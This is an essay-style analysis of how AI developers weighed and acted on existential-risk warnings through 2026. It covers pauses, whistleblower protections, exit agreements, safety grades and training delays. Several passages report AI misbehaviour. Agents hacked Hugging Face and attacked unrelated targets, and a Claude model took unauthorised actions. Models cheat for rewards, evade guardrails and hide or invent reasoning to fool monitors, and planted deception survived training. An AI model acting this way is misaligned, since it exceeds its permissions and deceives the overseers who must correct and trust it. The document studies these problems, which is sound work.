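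Safety research therefore makes sense even at the superforecasters' 0.38%. A company that would otherwise spend the money on making its models more capable, rather than on charity, could justify the research at a far lower probability. Showing test results to outside evaluators in confidence is a smaller sacrifice. It takes staff time and risks a few trade secrets, so it is hard to see how a developer that puts the risk anywhere near 0.1% could refuse. This reasoning does not extend to publishing details that would help someone build a weapon, because publication cannot be undone.

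If the probability of existential catastrophe is around 1%, a short delay is reasonable when the developer has specific work to do during it. Justifying a poorly planned delay can take a higher probability than justifying a worldwide halt, because a poorly planned delay has nearly the same drawbacks as a well-planned one and achieves far less.

The figures make a halt look better than it is, because the only harm they count is the deaths that AI would have prevented. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. Work could move to secret or military projects, enforcement could require an oppressive state, and hardware could keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden leap in AI when it ends. A temporary halt could also become permanent. Supporters answer that a well-designed halt would restrict hardware and research too, but that requires even more enforcement. A long halt is therefore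 probably justified only if the credence in existential catastrophe is at least several per cent and compliance can be checked reliably. Many of the surveyed experts already give estimates that high.

When a company considers halting alone, the probability it assigns to existential catastrophe matters less than whether the conditions of the race argument hold. If its withdrawal would leave a more reckless rival in the lead and change nothing else, a higher estimate is a stronger reason to stay. The same estimate is a reason to stop if withdrawing would slow the field or help bring about an agreement.

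The less a developer would lose by taking a step if the warning is wrong, the less confident it needs to be in the warning to take that step. If the step is also reversible, the developer can take it now and change course as it learns more. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, make this case for governments. They recommend that governments prepare ways to slow automated AI research and choose policies that would do little harm if the risks prove overblown.

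Waiting for proof would be a poor rule for steps like these. According to a commenter on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, Amodei once wrote that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". That standard is sensible for a long halt, but a developer who applied it to research or a six-week delay would repeat the mistake of the managers who asked Thiokol's engineers to prove that the shuttle would fail. Still, a series of short delays can become a long one, so a developer should give each delay an end date and extend it only if the planned tests find something worrying.

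## What developers and their critics owe each other

To choose sensible precautions, a developer needs to know exactly what its critics fear, and critics need to know what the developer has found before they can be that exact. The developer also owes an explanation to the people it may be endangering, most of whom never agreed to the risk. Critics don't put people in comparable danger, so they owe less, but a careless warning wastes attention and makes the next one easier to dismiss.

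### What a developer owes its critics

A developer should answer the strongest version of a warning, because the danger can be real even if a weaker version is wrong. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, crediting Anatol Rapoport, recommended describing your opponents' position so well that they would thank you for it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, says that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics". That fails Dennett's test because it describes the critics' motives instead of their position. Amodei came closer to passing when he conceded part of the objection that Anthropic speeds up the race.

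A developer should also publish its own estimate of existential risk and the reasoning behind it, so that critics can find the step where they disagree. Remarks by executives are a poor substitute, because an outsider can't tell which opinion guides the company when they differ. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that people must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

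Candour about risk can be used against developers in court, however. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, mentions a November 2026 lawsuit that aims to make AI companies stop, and Claims Journal reported that the complaint cites company leaders' own warnings. Lawyers will presumably advise those leaders to say less. If a law required every frontier developer to publish a risk estimate, the honest ones would at least not be the only targets.

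Developers should say in advance what evidence would change their course, since people who choose a standard after seeing the evidence can always decide that it falls short. Anthropic used to do this with binding commitments. In February 2026 it replaced them with recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow on its own. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained of a "moving goalpost" at four leading companies, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode. A company may have good reasons to revise a commitment, but it should publish those reasons well before the commitment applies, while nobody knows which decision the revision will favour.

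Critics also need the specific information their objection depends on. Someone who fears that AI is improving too fast to control learns little from a general assurance about safety. OpenAI recently published something more useful, a record of its base models' perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), and suggested that people could use it to follow progress and help pace it, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*.

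Finally, a developer should neither punish nor silence people who warn. OpenAI's record on this is the best documented, and it is mixed.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. People who refused could lose equity they had already earned. According to Quartz, Kokotajlo wrote that he had given up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI openly.

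Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. By the time of the Right to Warn letter in June, OpenAI was saying it had reversed the policy, according to Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*.

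Agreements like these also harm a company that has nothing to hide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a departing researcher has a 50% chance of publicly criticising the company if it is reckless and a 10% chance if it is careful. An outsider who thinks the two equally likely and then hears no criticism should lower the probability of recklessness from 50% to about 36% (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9)). If a secret promise cuts the chances of criticism to 5% and 1%, silence lowers that probability only to about 49%. Once outsiders learn that such promises exist, they can infer almost nothing from former employees' silence, even when the company deserves their trust.

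OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it no longer uses non-disparagement clauses, except where both sides promise not to disparage each other. Its confidentiality clauses can still restrict some public disclosures, but they exempt internal reports and reports to regulators.

Meta, by contrast, sought and obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that prohibits a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company or disparaging it, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The case doesn't concern existential risk, but a Meta researcher considering speaking out has probably heard of it.

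### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofit organisations that had criticised it. At the time, it was defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, who opposed its plans to change its corporate structure. One of the organisations was Encode, a small youth-led group that had campaigned for SB 53, California's AI safety law. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand for private messages, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees.

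Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk, and Kwon considered subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Calvin denied that Musk had funded Encode.

OpenAI's question about funding was fair, because critics should disclose their interests. But a company can find out who pays a group without reading its correspondence with legislators about a safety law. Legal demands are also a far greater burden for a group with a handful of staff than for OpenAI, so they can frighten critics even if nobody intended that. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

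### Three dismissals in 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) cites an open letter in which the researchers said he had removed sensitive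 details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI's research leaders gave a very different account, which Financial Express printed in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and promised to go ahead with plans to bring outside assessors into the company.

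Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule while doing work that managers already dislike. Outsiders can't tell, and Mowshowitz complains in *AI #190* that OpenAI offered no good explanation. Employers usually keep such matters private to protect the employee, but Korbak himself complained that he had no details. OpenAI could have given the three its reasons in writing and asked an independent reviewer to examine the evidence and publish a conclusion. Without that, the remaining staff have to guess which conversations with outside evaluators are safe, and many will be cautious.

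### The four Right to Warn principles since 2024

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024, called on companies to commit to four principles. One was not to make or enforce agreements that prohibit risk-related criticism, or punish such criticism by taking away vested economic benefits. Companies have made the most progress on this principle. OpenAI dropped most of its non-disparagement clauses, and Anthropic renounced such clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024.

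Another principle was a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Companies have made partial progress on this. By June 2026, only two of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Google and Meta had described theirs to the institute, which scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points.

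| Feature of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reporting that lets investigators reply | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Written answer within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety reports exempt from confidentiality agreements | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Protection for going to the media as a last resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Checks for retaliation for a year afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
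| Measures of how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 29 points | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

A zero often means only that the institute found no information. OpenAI, for example, told the institute that employees can report anonymously with technical protections. The zeros for measuring results matter more, because a well-written policy can still fail. If companies published how many reports they received and how many of the employees who made them later complained of retaliation, outsiders could start to judge whether the policies work.

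The signatories also wanted a culture of open criticism, in which employees could raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. The evidence that such a culture exists is mixed. More than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon's warning about their employer. The dismissals at OpenAI are evidence against it, if the researchers' account is right.

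The last principle has fared worst. It would bar companies from retaliating against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that employees should first raise their concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, once an adequate process exists. In the table, only Google scored full marks for protecting people who go to the media, and Anthropic and Meta scored zero.

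### What California's law protects

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some of these protections legal force. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose certain information. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

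The protection applies to reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. Illinois has passed a law with matching terms.

The law has many gaps. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents isn't a covered employee, so the law might not have protected Coxon, who worked on pretraining. Contractors aren't covered either. The law doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist, the public or an outside evaluator such as METR, so it may be of little use to Korbak and Balesni if the dispute was about their contact with evaluators. It also doesn't clearly protect an employee who thinks the whole enterprise is too dangerous but can't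 point to a specific danger. Older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but building a dangerous AI system is often legal.

Congress may go further. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports signs that whistleblower protections for AI staff could attract a supermajority in both houses. Supporters would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives to overcome a presidential veto.

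### What critics owe

Critics should make claims that somebody can check, because a company can do much more with those than with a prediction that AI will kill everyone. Korbak, for example, had been warning for months that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, and he considers such monitoring one of the best ways to catch misbehaviour. A company can test this warning by measuring how often a monitor that reads a model's reasoning catches planted misbehaviour, and comparing the result with those for older models.

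They should also say what evidence would count against their view. The 2025 statement on superintelligence did this only in part, because it made scientific consensus a condition for lifting the ban it called for but didn't say what evidence should convince the scientists. Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did better, naming particular findings and estimating how much each would change their views.

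Critics should also disclose their interests before anyone asks. Coxon pledged in November 2026 to donate equity, according to Mowshowitz, which makes it harder to argue that money motivated the warning. Executives who warn about their own products owe the same disclosure. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, Burke asked what they had to gain, at a time when both companies were trying to influence how governments would control AI.

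Critics should also separate what they know from what they fear. Korbak did this well after his dismissal. He reported as fact what OpenAI had told him, and wrote "I believe" before his own explanation, that the company fired him for raising concerns about monitoring. Wang was less careful when she wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was "clear" and that those who raised concerns could be next. Her fear is reasonable, but it assumes the disputed explanation of why the three lost their jobs.

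A critic who does none of this may still be right about the danger, but the developer will have to do more of the work of finding out.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades the companies

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index covers engagement mainly in two of its six parts. "Governance and accountability" includes whistleblowing, and "information sharing" includes how openly leaders discuss extreme risks. A third part, "existential safety", covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or surpass people.

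| Company | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B+ | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | B- | D | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | F |

The institute campaigns as well as grading companies. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause and the 2025 statement against superintelligence. One of its ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed the 2025 statement, so a company could lose marks for its opinion, however openly it explained that opinion. The effect is probably small, since the head of Z.ai signed the statement and the company still got a D.

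The choice of judges is a bigger problem. Seven experts set the grades, and the Future of Life Institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which published a joint open letter with the institute in 2023. OpenAI had also subpoenaed Encode the year before the grading. Another judge, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. Their views don't make their grades wrong, and the institute publishes the evidence it gave the judges. But it keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether the campaigners graded more harshly than the others.

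Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. It ignored repeated requests to fill in the institute's survey, as did Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the lowest grades partly reflect a failure to respond. The grades rest on evidence up to 3 June 2026 and don't account for the dismissals at OpenAI.

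### Three hard cases

Some warnings are sincere but too vague to act on. In February 2026 several safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week, as Barrett (2026) describes in *AI safety shake-up*. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises, and that he had seen how hard it is for people to let their values govern their actions.

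No company can change a policy in response to that. But someone in Sharma's position might have a specific decision in mind and be vague out of loyalty or fear of breaking a confidentiality agreement. So the company should ask which decisions were troubling and what the person expected to go wrong. A board member, or someone else outside the person's chain of management, could hold the conversation and waive confidentiality for it. If the person says nothing the company can check, it can reasonably set the warning aside, keep a record of it and watch whether others leave with the same worry.

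A warning can also depend on information that would be dangerous to publish. Suppose a researcher finds that a model gives working instructions for making a lethal virus. Publishing the instructions as proof could help someone make the virus, but without proof the public has little reason to believe the claim. The researcher should report it through the developer's internal channel first and then to the authorities, a disclosure that SB 53 protects. The developer should let a few outsiders, including at least one its critics trust, examine the evidence in secure conditions. It should also let them announce whether the evidence supports the warning.

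Companies can abuse this arrangement by labeling embarrassing information hazardous. A useful test is whether a detail would help an attacker or only embarrass the company. Instructions for making the virus would help an attacker, but an email showing that a manager ignored the researcher's report would not. Employees should be free to reveal that email if the other channels fail.

Some critics will accept only a decision to stop. They can be right, even if executives see no point in talking to them. Boisjoly would also have accepted only one answer on the night before *Challenger*'s launch, and he was right. The developer owes such critics the evidence they need to make their argument and a clear account of when it would stop. It doesn't owe them agreement, or endless meetings after it has answered.

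These critics should explain what would allow development to resume, and admit it if a smaller step would lower the risk. They can still decline to help design that step. They may not want to lend their names to a slightly safer version of a programme they still think is indefensible, and the company shouldn't treat that as bad faith.

### Listening without changing anything

A company could meet its critics, publish thoughtful replies and still build exactly what it had planned. In May 2024, after senior safety staff had left OpenAI, raising doubts about the company, it formed a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI announced at the same time that it had begun training its next frontier model.

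The institute's grades give the objection some support. All nine companies did better on information sharing than on existential safety, and Anthropic got a B+ on the first and a D+ on the second. The two categories measure different things, so the size of the gap has no precise meaning. But in the judges' opinion, anyone who took Anthropic's openness as proof that it was prepared would be badly mistaken.

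Critics and the company should agree at the start on the questions and on a date for written answers. The company would then have to state which decisions the criticism had changed, or explain why it had changed none. Changing nothing is a reasonable response to a bad argument, and other people could read the exchange and decide whether the argument was bad. Critics should refuse any confidentiality terms that would prevent them from revealing that nothing had changed. Refusing to engage at all wouldn't help, because they would then know even less about what the company was doing.

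## Acknowledging a warning and acting on it

In 2023 the leading AI developers either disputed warnings of existential risk or agreed with them and kept developing their systems. By December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both postponed some of their own training for safety reasons. Over those years, what executives said changed much more than what their companies did.

### From rejection to a halt

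A developer can reject a warning, acknowledge it, do safety research, promise to hold back under certain conditions, delay its work or halt it. It gives up almost nothing by acknowledging a risk. Safety research costs money, but some of it also improves the product. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, points out in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that training on human feedback, a product of alignment research, was also key to building the first AI assistants. A conditional promise requires no sacrifice until the condition is met, and a company can choose a condition that probably never will be, such as every rival agreeing to stop. A developer loses time if it delays or halts its work, and a halt has no set end date.

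Responses further along this scale are harder to explain as public relations, but they aren't always more useful. A delay that nobody uses for safety work may achieve less than a good research project. Delaying only the release keeps a model away from customers who might misuse it, but does little to prevent loss of control if the company's own staff are using that model to build the next one.

### 2023 to 2025: agreement without restraint

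The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but all three signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk two months later. Altman publicly rejected the pause because he thought the letter missed technical nuance, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026). Signing the statement was consistent with rejecting the pause, because the statement committed nobody to any action. Musk signed the letter in the same month that he incorporated a new AI company, xAI.

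Meta came closest to rejecting the warnings outright. LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". Meta's conduct at least matched his opinion, since it had no reason to slow down if it saw no danger.

OpenAI went beyond acknowledgement in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much cleverer than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups, which may have been a sensible way to organise research but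 left no team to which it owed the 20%.

Anthropic's founders argued that nobody could lead on safety without building advanced models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 project that depended on such models. Hubinger's team was trying to give a version of Claude the secret goal of saying "paperclip" as often as possible, then see whether standard training would remove it. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported that deception they had planted in models could survive such training. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an alarming result, but it didn't treat it as a reason to stop building larger models.

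Conditional promises became common in 2024. At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments on safety testing. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, conceded that companies' conditional promises were often vague and poorly justified. He compared them to an early version of a product, which a company releases, learns from and improves. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic soon afterwards, was right that nobody knew enough to write perfect rules. But a company that can revise a promise at any time can also weaken it just before it would apply.

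By mid-2025 executives were openly acknowledging the risk. According to Holod's *СМИ* (2025), a Russian-language summary of reporting by Axios, Musk put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 20% and Pichai considered it fairly high. Both men's companies kept developing AI. At least ten people, several of them senior, had left leading companies because of fears about this risk.

The October 2025 statement went much further than the sentence on extinction by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI didn't sign it. Meta had set up a division called Superintelligence Labs a few months earlier. The head of Z.ai did sign, but the Future of Life Institute's judges later gave the company a failing grade on existential safety, so signing even a demanding statement is a poor guide to conduct.

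### July and August 2026: the first pauses

Some of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 had the power to slow a company down themselves. They included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. None of the 20 signatories the organisers list first works for xAI or a Chinese developer. The signatories asked for tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve without halting development, but they didn't promise to use them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would like companies to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

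That same month, Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the industry's need to adjust its pace, according to Exame. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, noted in her comment on the statement that Hassabis was among the leaders who had publicly supported being able to slow down.

OpenAI was the first to announce a pause, saying on 18 August that it had stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that the company used the time to secure its research environments, test its defences and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs continued, but its largest planned run remained on hold.

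OpenAI cited as its reasons the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. The framework is a published policy that ties a model's capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI was also slowing Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is some evidence that conditional promises work, since OpenAI had written most of the framework in 2023, when such dangers were theoretical. But OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. On 1 September it said that Astra had reached the critical level and that it would soon release the model broadly anyway. Only trusted testers would have access to the strongest hacking abilities at first, as Axios reports in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

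In August Anthropic was still arguing that its commitment to safety hadn't changed. Around the start of September it disclosed that, after two incidents reported in late July, it too had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that in one of the incidents, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions.

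Anthropic was also using a stronger model that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, autonomous tasks and producing data. Keeping the model private protected the public from its misuse. But if it helped staff build better models, using it internally may also have brought forward the dangers that withholding it seemed to postpone.

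### September 2026: the chief scientist, the resignation and the plan

Pachocki's essay, dated 6 September, makes a technical case for slowing down. Alignment training can fail when a model meets situations unlike those in its training, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of when this will happen, so developers have to check how models behave. OpenAI's main method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable because models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, can increasingly manipulate that reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

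He concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which he wants governments or auditors to enforce. He thinks the strongest reason to continue quickly is that the world needs powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against dangerous AI. He accepts this reason but does not think it excuses recklessness.

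"Much longer" does not specify a date, and OpenAI was speeding up in other ways. Fortune (2026) reports that, in a post published alongside the essay, OpenAI said its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours had needed human help. But Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

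Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September and accused AI companies in a post of "gambling with our lives". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the post passed 150 million views. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his shares would have vested and no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Hubinger, Marks and Christiano publicly backed him. On 10 September, two other researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind also published concerns about the speed of development.

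Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do. Hubinger stayed and wrote that Anthropic was doing everything it could but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, pregătit să tragă frâna dezvoltării IA*. If he is right on both points, the company's best efforts may not be enough, and anyone who stays needs another reason to think staying helps.

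That week Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, possibly together with rivals, though he expected some might refuse. He had rejected a pause in 2023, so this was a real change, but not yet a decision. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI later disclosed that it had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, which set it back against competitors.

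In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that developers admit outside evaluators with access close to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei had good reason to want government support for coordination, because companies that jointly limit their output can break competition law, but he still left the speed of Anthropic's own progress out of the commitment.

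OpenAI soon made the same promise about evaluators. Altman wrote on 14 September that AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future, or if power ended up with a single person or company. Musk and Pichai gave their clearest commitments on 29 September, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. None of these measures requires a company to delay a model, and the accord isn't legally enforceable.

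### November 2026: fears inside, six weeks outside

On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies' strongest internal models were safe to release. One concern was that reinforcement learning teaches advanced models to cheat for rewards and get around their guardrails, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Another was that models hide their reasoning or invent explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

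According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI said it had new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Both replies acknowledge the problem, but neither gives a condition under which the company would stop.

Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the improvements weren't good enough by January.

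Anthropic's staff had work to do while the pretraining of its next model was delayed. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun to require tightly restricted computers for its most sensitive models. Engineers had dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei admits it will make up for part of the delay.

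Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks that even this short wait would limit runaway self-improvement, because people would have time to review each model before using it to build the next.

The effect depends on how often new models arrive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If it finished training models at the same interval, each could still work on its successor for 34 of the 48 days. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days after a large jump in capability. With a new model every 48 days, a wait that long would prevent a model from contributing to its immediate successor at all, a much greater restriction than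 the one Anthropic has accepted.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and raising the limits as safety methods improve. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every developer should be willing to make the same commitment. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Until they specify these details, nobody can tell whether the promise would restrain OpenAI.

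### Releases in the same months

The companies kept releasing new models throughout. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, between its August pause and Altman's meeting with staff. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before his second. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unsympathetic account of Anthropic's plans. In September, Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

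The pauses may have been real despite these releases. OpenAI and Anthropic had said that they would slow down, not stop. A pause in training affects releases only months later, and a model released in November had finished its main training earlier. Anthropic also held back general releases of newer frontier models until it could detect misuse better. The test will be whether the models of 2027 arrive later, or with better safeguards, than they otherwise would have.

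| Developer | Furthest response by December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delay | Training pauses in August and September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Delay | Summer training pause; next pretraining run moved to January 2027 |
| Google | Conditional promise | Seoul commitments |
| Meta | Conditional promise | Seoul commitments, after LeCun's rejection of the risk in 2023 |
| xAI | Conditional promise | Seoul commitments |
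| Z.ai | Conditional promise | Seoul commitments; its head also backed a ban on superintelligence |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Safety work | Chinese commitments on testing |

No developer in the table has halted, and Meta may even have sped up. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts the two companies in August 2026.

### Why did OpenAI and Anthropic slow down?

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI progress accelerated from about the summer of 2026 because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets that had nothing to do with their task. He thinks a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage.

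The order of events supports him. OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training before Coxon resigned, so the resignation and the public alarm that followed can't have caused those pauses. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the Hugging Face incident had begun a broader shift in thinking at AI companies. It also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during hacking tests, most of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore had evidence about its own models as well as OpenAI's.

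The incident probably wasn't the only cause. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, wrote that people he knew at the companies had begun to change their minds in June because models were becoming more capable and more persistent. That is one person's impression, but it fits Amodei's point about acceleration. Anthropic had also held Mythos back from February to June, before the incident.

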